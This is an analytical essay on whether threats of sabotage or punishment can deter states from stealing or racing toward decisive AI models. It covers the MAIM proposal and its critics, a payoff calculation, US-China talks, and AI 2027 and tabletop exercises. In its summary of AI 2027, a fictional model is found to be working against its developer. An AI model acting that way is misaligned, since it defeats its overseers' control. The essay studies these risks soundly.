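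Other evidence is just as ambiguous. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that Iran had gathered centrifuges in a fortified complex under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. Some American officials thought Iran was trying to keep equipment out of reach of American bombs. It might want the centrifuges for a secret weapons programme or might just not want to lose them. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) still described the main sites as badly damaged and the uranium as enough for up to ten bombs. A month later, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran might have growing reason to build a weapon.

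IAEA head Rafael Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's November report *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. This is consistent with a programme that has stopped, but also with one that has moved, because a state working in secret has good reason to leave its ruins alone, as Iraq did after 1981.

Inspectors can't settle the question, because Iran will not let them into the damaged sites until the war has ended for good and the United States has met Iran's conditions. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by mid-November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material to other uses.

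By bombing Iran, the United States and Israel lost the kind of inspections that had made American threats work in Taiwan, and with them some of their ability to know when to threaten Iran again. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later, the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*.

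The two campaigns clearly caused delay. Deterrence could reasonably explain Iran's caution between them, but so could the damage itself. The campaigns may also have provoked Iran, and that could take years to show, as it did in Iraq.

Other governments may also have drawn conclusions from the June strikes on Iran. *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy* (Horschig, 2025) argues that the strikes did not set back efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and may have strengthened them. A government could instead decide that Iran should have gone on to build a bomb, as North Korea did. *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* (Narang and Vaddi, 2025) examines what would-be nuclear powers learned from the strikes and argues that the United States can still discourage them.

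### Targets that could hit back

Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but Iran still did serious harm after February 2026 by severely restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which blocked about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. Fear of retaliation can prevent an attack even when the target's main threat is conventional. Reiter quotes the American general Gary Luck's warning that "they will be coming south", meaning that North Korea would probably invade South Korea if its reactors were bombed as Israel had bombed Iraq's.

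The Soviet Union was the only one of the three targets with nuclear weapons, and the United States sabotaged it covertly. Covert sabotage suited a nuclear-armed target because the altered goods did harm only where the Soviets had chosen to install something they had stolen, and Moscow could hardly have protested without admitting the theft. If it had discovered the sabotage, it could have thrown the goods away and said nothing. A government would find it much harder to ignore an explosion at its main data centre. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction want the great powers to threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage, even though all the likely targets have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

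## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. They proposed that each great power threaten to disable any foreign AI project that might give its owner a decisive advantage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, when neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting a devastating one in return. Unlike the loss from an indictment or a sanction, the loss from sabotage grows with the value of the project, as the optimistic prediction about deterrence requires.

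### The ladder of responses

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear power. Rivals could not rely on the state's promises of restraint, because nothing would make it keep them once it had superintelligence. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. A great power would therefore rather attack a project to build superintelligence than wait for it to finish.

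They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A state that managed this might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could overcome.

Spying is at the bottom of the ladder, because a state has to know what its rival is doing. The next steps are covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and their power supplies. The top step is hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis gives two reasons for escalating gradually. The rival gets a chance to back down at each step, and the attacker may not know in advance how far it has to go.

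Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest ways to keep these threats from causing a war by mistake. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered dangerous. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid fortifying them heavily enough to alarm rivals. In time, inspectors and technical checks on chips would replace some of the spying.

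Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the scheme differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM acts before the dangerous project is complete. The state following MAIM can also stay anonymous, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a rival that never learns who is responsible. If the deterrence inequality is applied to a bid for dominance instead of a theft, most of the ladder lowers p, the chance of success, and only the top adds much to the penalty, S.

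### Seeing a dangerous project in time

A state must detect a rival's AI project before it can sabotage it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China would both struggle to track each other's progress. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but new algorithms and training methods may matter as much and are much harder to observe. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because it needed much less money and hardware than leading American models. A spy agency would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites. Each side could also spread false information to look less advanced than it was.

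Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack a harmless project. If the United States overlooked an important new model design, it might not get another chance to respond. Arnold expects a frightened government to prefer attacking early, and its rival, knowing this, might attack even earlier.

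Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than their plan. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers that reasoning circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, but would need a successful threat before it could send in inspectors.

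A state could escape the circle by threatening unrelated targets until its rival opened its laboratories, but Abecassis points out that states have good reason to resist such blackmail. Taiwan depended on the United States for protection when it gave in to intrusive American demands, whereas neither the United States nor China depends on the other for protection.

### Where the red line lies

AI progress comes in small steps, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, whereas the launch of a nuclear missile is unmistakable. A state can use what strategists call salami slicing, adding a little computing power each month or automating slightly more of its research, without ever doing anything that obviously justifies an attack.

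Abecassis adds that even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. A model can also gain abilities after training, when engineers improve the software around it. A model built to write better programs will usually be better at AI research too, so a government can't easily forbid improvements in AI research ability without also restricting improvements in programming.

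Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that a threat can work even without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival appears eager to test that threshold. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later assessment of both sides. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more careful than if it could intrude freely.

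Vague limits work best on conduct that a state can easily avoid. Russia, for example, loses little by keeping its aircraft well away from NATO airspace. But a country that leads in AI would give up much of its lead by staying well away from automated research, so it will want to go as close to the limit as it safely can, and to do that it needs to know where the limit is.

### How much delay sabotage would buy

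In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a threat to destroy a project may not persuade its owner to stop, because halting it voluntarily would leave the owner about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Suppose a state thinks sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of stopping its bid for superintelligence. It has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding if it goes ahead and none if it gives up, so it should try unless a failed attempt would leave it worse off than giving up.

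Sabotage might also do less damage than the proposal assumes. Engineers watch a training run closely, and if someone corrupts it they can go back to an earlier saved version. According to MIRI, destroying chips through a cyberattack would be harder than destroying centrifuges, because different organisations run different hardware and could cut the power before the attack spread. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges. He concludes that sabotage alone would slow a rival without stopping it, so a state that wanted to deter a bid for dominance would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

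Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than that. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, security at most laboratories is lax, and an attack on the supply chain for advanced chips could stop deliveries for months or years. Protecting all of this would take money and time away from research. They also think threats that slowed a determined state, or steered it away from the riskiest methods, would be useful even if the state eventually built superintelligence. Delaney suggests that a saboteur could also cause delay by claiming to have hidden a fault in a model, since the owner might then hesitate to use it for military purposes.

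Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison of MAIM to the continuing American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme has become less convincing since they made it in September 2025. The bombing in June 2025 delayed the programme by only three to nine months, and war resumed in February 2026. A delay of a few months might be enough for a state that was only slightly behind in AI, but that state would have to keep repeating the sabotage to stay level, while the victim learned to resist it.

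### Whether sabotage would lead to war

The targets that matter most belong to countries with nuclear weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack. He and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other for signs it could easily misread.

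Wildeford and Delaney point out that a threat of sabotage can itself be deterred. In 2018 the US government declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres, while also making the centres harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits. It would also keep an outright American victory possible.

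In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say the real aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance, and that sabotaging its project would be self-defence. Most governments don't agree now, but MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone adopts their proposal, and think agreed steps and warnings would make this less dangerous. This reasonably answers the charge that they are creating the danger. It doesn't establish that either government would carry out the threat, and the threat deters only if the other government believes it would.

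Delaney estimated a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China would attack American AI development seriously enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and multiplying them treats them as largely independent. Delaney acknowledges that they are not entirely independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

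Two RAND proposals would make AI projects harder to attack instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own so that an attack would fail anyway. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state gains control over the others, and most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts also expect a gradual contest. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes to deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive it. Whether states expose or protect their AI projects also affects theft, because many defences keep out both saboteurs and thieves.

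### Theft as an alternative to sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang aim their threats at a state that is trying to get ahead, but the most likely thief is one trying not to fall behind. Wildeford and Delaney believed that China could very probably steal an American model, and that this could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Delaney later argued that a country that can keep stealing its rival's best models never faces a large gap, so it has no need for sabotage. He added that a shortage of chips could leave China behind even with the same models. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's joint article suggested that stealing weights is arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it too reduces the leader's advantage.

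If this is right, some thefts make war less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Perfect security would rule out theft, the safer of those two options, and remove much of the warning that spies provide.

The proposal depends on the kind of access that thieves want. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, observes that spying to monitor a rival's progress differs little from stealing its secrets to overtake it. An agent who can tell how much of a laboratory's research is automated may also be able to copy its methods, and perhaps its models. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM over an American race should oppose the highest of RAND's security levels, because rivals need to see what laboratories are doing. Without that level of security,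 the weights would be exposed to the governments most able to use them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for protecting model weights from terrorists and other dangerous groups. A developer could in principle keep those groups out while remaining vulnerable to Chinese or American intelligence agencies, which have far greater resources. But a government that stole the weights might protect them less carefully than the developer did, and one of those groups could then steal them from it.

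Theft does not always restore a balance. A thief with plenty of chips may overtake the owner by taking an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. The leading state can steal methods from a follower and extend its lead. A stolen model could also be dangerous if it proves hard to control, because the thief would lack the engineers who know its faults. In each case, a rival would have grounds to make the kind of threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

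Like the American nuclear sanctions on Pakistan, however, the threat would apply to what the thief did with the technology, not to the theft itself. A state that used a stolen model for fully automated AI research would cross the proposed red line, but one that used it to write software, find weaknesses in foreign networks or plan military operations might gain a great deal without ever crossing it. MAIM could therefore make theft less attractive by deterring the most valuable use of a stolen model, while leaving a strong incentive to steal it for other purposes.

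### What an owner could threaten to destroy

An owner that wanted to deter the theft itself would have to make a separate threat. It could threaten to attack the chips that run the stolen weights or to punish the thief in some unrelated way, but it could not threaten to take the weights back.

The chips are a harder target after a theft than during training. Training a leading model usually requires a huge number of chips working closely together, often at one site. Each copy of a finished model needs far fewer chips, and the copies can run in separate buildings. A thief could spread them across commercial data centres that also serve banks and hospitals. The owner would then have to attack much of its rival's digital economy to shut the model down. Sabotage would be easier if the thief used the model for large-scale automated research, because that would require much more computing power.

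The owner of a stolen model can attack unrelated targets even if it cannot find the model, but such attacks punish the thief without reducing what it has gained. Restricting chip sales to the thief would impose some punishment and remove some of the gain, with little danger of war. The United States has allowed some sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The United States could threaten to cancel those licences if it caught China stealing a model. China would then risk losing the chips it still expected to buy, but those it already owned would keep working.

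### Threatening a nuclear-armed thief

The economist Thomas Schelling addressed a similar problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government cannot believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose over a limited loss, because it would suffer terribly too, but it can threaten to do something that might lead to war even if neither side wants one. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American naval blockade created a risk that a clash at sea would escalate, which the Soviet Union could end by withdrawing its missiles.

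An owner could create a similar risk by attacking the data centres that ran its stolen model. But the thief would have no clear way to end the confrontation, because the owner could not see whether it had deleted every copy of the model. In the Cuban crisis, American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when such a threat could work. Suppose that the owner loses as much from the theft as the thief gains, and that each would consider a nuclear war 100 times worse than losing that amount. The owner can respond by striking the thief's chips, which undoes part of the theft but carries some risk of nuclear war. The owner will strike only if the share it recovers is worth that risk. The thief will hold back only if its expected losses from the strike and a possible war exceed what the theft is worth.

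| Share of the theft that strikes undo | Chance that the owner identifies the thief | Largest risk of war the owner would accept | Smallest risk of war that would deter the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Certain | 0.2 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | Certain | 0.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 80 per cent | Certain | 0.8 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 80 per cent | One in five | 0.8 per cent | 4.2 per cent |

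The threat works comfortably only when strikes would undo 80 per cent of the theft and the thief is sure the owner will identify it. If strikes would undo only 20 per cent, the owner won't run a risk large enough to deter the thief. Making nuclear war worse for both sides doesn't help, because it lowers the risk the owner will run and the risk needed to deter the thief in the same proportion. The threat's success depends on how much of the theft the owner can undo, which may be very little if the weights are already running in many data centres. The calculation also assumes that the owner can choose the level of risk precisely, whereas in a real crisis it could only guess.

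Research on preventive war suggests that the assumption of equal stakes probably favours the owner. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained that a state that expects to become weaker may attack while it still can, because its rival cannot commit to honouring generous terms once it is stronger. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), found the same difficulty behind several kinds of conflict. Broadly, it leads to war when power is shifting so fast and so far that the declining state would lose more by waiting than by fighting.

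Nuclear weapons make fighting so destructive that very few shifts in power are large enough to justify it. In 1969, when China had only a small nuclear arsenal, Soviet officials hinted after border clashes with China that they might attack its nuclear sites. China soon agreed to talks about the border, but it kept its weapons and the Soviet Union did not attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in effect claim that superintelligence would be an exception, because a state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have little reason to wait.

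But in most plausible thefts, the thief is the state facing decline, while the owner's power is growing. If the theft brings the two level, the owner loses its chance of dominance and returns to a balance it had lived with before, while the thief escapes being dominated. A leader who has come to count on dominance may feel its loss keenly, but being dominated by a rival would be worse. The thief should therefore be willing to take more risk than the owner. The owner's threat becomes more believable if the theft would put the thief well ahead, for instance because the thief had more chips.

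Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), ask why a state would begin an arms programme that could provoke a preventive war. If its rival could see the programme clearly and would rather fight than accept the result, the state should not begin, and there would be no war. They argue that war happens when states can hide what they are doing and rivals have to guess. They apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have.

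Copying a file would be among the easiest changes in military power to hide, so their theory predicts that threats will fail to stop some thefts and that a model's owner may attack a country that stole nothing. Suppose a Chinese company suddenly matched the best American model. It might have stolen the weights, distilled the model through false accounts, or made its own discovery. The US government would have to decide which had happened before the company's new model became too powerful to confront.

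An owner could still credibly threaten a nuclear-armed thief with cancelled chip licences, cyberattacks, and covert sabotage of the data centres that ran the model. A threat to launch missiles over a theft would be much less credible, unless the thief seemed about to use the model to disarm the owner. Even the credible threats would deter a theft only if the owner made them beforehand, and the United States has not publicly made any of them.

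### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments now have a forum where they could discuss such limits. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called them an AI dialogue and an AI incident channel, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments planned to hold the next exchange by November.

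Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims before he travelled to China that month for Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and keep people in charge of the technology, though he had no illusions about the two countries' differences. He also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said at the time that they were still setting up the incident channel.

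The main reported result of the Shenzhen meeting is an understanding that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described it to CNBC, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. At a regional summit in the same city, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. By late November, the process had produced a dialogue, a channel that was still being set up in the middle of the month, and this unwritten understanding, which does not address theft.

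Neither government's description of the dialogue mentions theft, distillation or sabotage, and Bessent's reported remarks don't either. The two governments may have discussed these in private, but both have reasons to avoid the subject. China denies that its AI industry depends on stolen technology, and the United States would have to say whether its own spies would leave Chinese models alone. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, which also came with a hotline and regular meetings, did include a promise about theft.

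The channel could still be useful in a crisis over a model. If a data centre failed, its owner could ask the other government whether it was responsible before retaliating. An owner that discovered a theft could privately warn the thief not to use the model for automated research, though the warning might reveal how the owner found out. A working hotline would also make an accidental war less likely, which would weaken any threat that relied on the risk of such a war.

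Much depends on what the two governments count as a serious incident, which they have not publicly defined. A state that lost control of a stolen model would have an urgent reason to warn the owner, who would know the model best, but it would probably have to admit the theft to explain the problem.

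## AI 2027 and other exercises in which a leading model is stolen

Nobody has publicly documented a state stealing an AI model that both sides regarded as decisive, so forecasters and officials have had to imagine such a theft. Some have written stories about it, and others have run tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies responding to a crisis.

The best-known story is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, to the end of 2027.

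### Why China waits before it steals

In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain by the middle of 2026. American export controls have left China with about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese intelligence already collects OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets and now plans to steal a model's weights. It expects to succeed perhaps once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

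In AI 2027, China passes up Agent-1 and waits to steal a stronger model. Stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would have made Chinese research nearly 50 per cent faster. Agent-2, which OpenBrain has by January 2027 and keeps for its own use, triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. If only the extra speed matters, Agent-2 is about four times as useful to a thief. Waiting is then the better choice unless the chance of success falls below a quarter of what it was, ignoring the months of use that China gives up. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government, which adds security requirements to its contract with the company. The requirements come too late to prevent the theft, which China's leaders order once they recognise how important Agent-2 is.

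The only downside these leaders weigh is losing their access to OpenBrain. The story mentions no American threat of sanctions or attack for stealing a model, just as nobody warned the Soviet Union of a penalty before it stole atomic secrets. The prospect of tighter security doesn't prevent the theft, and it gives China a reason to save its one attempt for a more valuable model.

### Why the American retaliation achieves little

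OpenBrain quickly notices the theft and finds unmistakable signs of a state operation. The president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. These resemble the lower steps of MAIM's ladder, except that nobody announced them in advance. But by then China has 40 per cent of its AI computing power at one heavily guarded site with no outside connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent gets Agent-2 running.

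In terms of the deterrence inequality, attribution and punishment are both nearly certain, but the penalty is tiny because China prepared for sabotage before it stole anything. The Americans also have very little time. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project estimates that within about a month the stolen model would help DeepCent use its chips almost as efficiently as American companies use theirs.

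A shortage of chips holds DeepCent back more than the cyberattacks do. OpenBrain alone has twice DeepCent's computing power. In August 2027 DeepCent is still two months behind OpenBrain and progressing at about half its pace. The White House tightens export controls and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty fail, and officials in Beijing discuss another theft or action against Taiwan.

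The theft also makes it harder for OpenBrain to be careful, so a theft can make the race more dangerous even if the thief doesn't win. In the autumn, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model is working against the company, and asks to stop using the model. Those who want to keep using it point out that DeepCent is only two months behind.

The American characters don't punish the theft by cancelling China's licences to buy chips, and the story's figures suggest that doing so would have had only a modest effect. The AI Futures Project expected China to add the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in the year to mid-2026: 800,000 from Chinese production, 450,000 from smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports. Ending legal sales would therefore have removed about a sixth of the new supply. These forecasts date from April 2025, and a threat to end legal sales would be stronger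 if the legal trade were larger.

### The forecast behind the story

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains the assumptions about theft and sabotage in AI 2027. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the story, used RAND's five security levels. At each level, a company has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. Dean also estimated how much each country's sabotage would slow the other's AI research.

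| Date | OpenBrain's security level for weights | DeepCent's security level for weights | Slowdown of DeepCent | Slowdown of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 3 | 4 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 4 | 4 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 40% | 5% |

Level 4 security should stop the ordinary operations of a leading intelligence service. In AI 2027, DeepCent reaches this level before OpenBrain because China has gathered its AI work in one place and fears American sabotage. For part of 2027, DeepCent is therefore better protected than OpenBrain, the company it stole from.

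Sabotage becomes effective only late in the year. In a small poll that Dean used, security specialists thought the United States would need AI roughly 10 to 50 times better at hacking than China's to slow Chinese research by about a third. He measured an AI's hacking ability by the longest task it could complete with a 50 per cent success rate, counted in the hours a top team of five people would need. His figures for April 2027 are 24 hours for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent, a ratio of only 2.4. The ratio reaches 50 in December, ten months after the theft. Even then, a 40 per cent slowdown would leave DeepCent's AI speeding up research 200-fold instead of about 330-fold. If these estimates are anywhere near right, the threat of cyber sabotage is weakest in the months when it is most needed to deter a thief.

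At an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen thought no company would reach the highest security level without government help and strong legal pressure. In January 2025 a group of ten estimated a 46.9 per cent chance that the US government would learn of a theft in 2027 within a month. Dean raised that figure because he expected the government to be watching closely by then. Deterrence therefore fails in AI 2027 even though the scenario makes prompt detection more likely than the group expected.

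The polls were small, and people who attend workshops on AI security probably worry about theft more than most. Some of the forecast is also based on the atomic precedent, so the story can't independently confirm what the Soviet case suggests. Dean assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the American employees with access to the most useful secrets were leaking them to China, roughly the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's thousand most important staff.

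### How the predictions have held up

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on measurable predictions for 2025 at about 65 per cent of the expected pace. At that rate, the rapid advance forecast for 2027 would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the project thought slower growth in computing power could delay it further. The paper didn't assess the theft or the retaliation, whose forecast dates had not yet arrived, or comment on whether companies had reached the predicted security levels.

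They thought AI had become very good at helping people hack, but they were unsure how well it hacked alone, and they were writing before most of the year's new models appeared. They also thought the top American companies were at most two months apart, whereas they had predicted gaps of three to nine months. If several companies have nearly equal models, a state that loses its access to one can try to steal another, so it has less reason to wait for the right moment.

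The AI Futures Project later published another story on its blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which China again learns from spies what Agent-2 can do and steals it, this time with little attempt at subtlety. The repetition shows that the group still found the idea plausible, but it adds little evidence because the second story reuses OpenBrain, DeepCent and Agent-2 from the first, although it adds other American companies.

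### What players have done

No published exercise appears to report how players weighed stealing a decisive model against a penalty they had been warned about. The closest is Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and companies competing to develop AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collects what the game's senior facilitators learned from 43 sessions, and lists espionage first among the patterns they noticed. Teams playing governments and teams playing companies both often used hacking to spy. In one example, the Chinese government secretly breaks into Alphabet, Google's parent company, to watch its research and copy the results. In another, it bribes Chinese nationals at Western AI companies.

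Players evidently see stealing as a normal move in such a race. But each team in the game has a score for cyber power and can develop hacking tools, which makes stealing an obvious thing to try. The facilitators also described patterns rather than counting how often each team stole, and their examples don't show what punishment the players expected.

The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise, which begins in April 2027, after China has stolen the weights. The designers start there because they doubt that any company's security will soon be good enough to prevent the theft. The exercise therefore tests how the Americans respond to a rival that has the model, not whether anyone would choose to steal it. According to the project's *About Us* page, it has run the exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people in each four-hour session. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic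 and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

Cyberattacks happen in every session. Players sometimes invade Taiwan, and a few sessions have ended in world war. The group doesn't say which of these moves were responses to the theft rather than part of the race. If "a few" means three, about one session in ten ended in world war, whereas the owner in the invented calculation about a nuclear-armed thief would accept a risk of less than 1 per cent. Players may have ended up in wars they didn't intend, or taken risks that a real president would refuse.

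RAND has run a larger series for policymakers, researchers and people in the industry. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 two-hour sessions in a year, covering nine different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six of these sessions. In the scenario, players advised the president after American intelligence discovered a $200 billion Chinese programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have built AGI and asked for government support.

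These players had to decide how much risk to take over a possibly decisive technology, though they weren't responding to a theft. Those who thought that developing it first would bring a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even if these made relations between the two countries somewhat less stable. Those who worried most about the technology's safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. This partly supports the view that threats become more believable as the stakes rise, but a would-be thief would also have to guess which group had more influence over the president. Players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave a first mover such an advantage, which suggests that they could not settle the question themselves.

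Two other exercises are less relevant because they involve attacks that everyone can see, whereas a government may not learn for months that a model has been stolen from one of its companies. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran four sessions in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to respond to a deadly cyberattack. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, who played cabinet ministers responding to criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

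### What imagined thefts can and cannot settle

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, described its main limitation in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A detailed forecast is more useful to think with than a vague one, but less likely to come true. Suppose that China waits for the better model, the theft succeeds, the United States notices quickly, it retaliates with cyberattacks and the attacks fail. If each step had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about one in three. Lifland and his co-writers thought the theft likely, but they chose to make the retaliation fail.

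Players in an exercise make their own choices but face no real consequences for bad ones, even for ordering an invasion of Taiwan. The person playing China may also be a journalist or an engineer from San Francisco who has to guess what Beijing fears. In RAND's sessions, staff gave players a list of possible actions, so if nobody chose an option, it may have been because it wasn't on the list.

These exercises are better evidence of how informed people think about the problem. Such people turn readily to cyberattacks and tighter security, and some turn to military force. In the AI Futures Project's story, nobody in Washington tells Beijing in advance what the penalty for a theft would be, or offers chips or a treaty in return for restraint. Its writers may have considered such a warning useless or not thought of it.

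An exercise could test directly whether threats deter theft by starting before the model is stolen. The organisers could give half the Chinese teams an explicit American threat and the other half none, then count how many in each group stole the model. They would need many sessions, because if 12 of 15 teams stole it without a threat and 8 of 15 stole it despite one, the difference could easily be chance.
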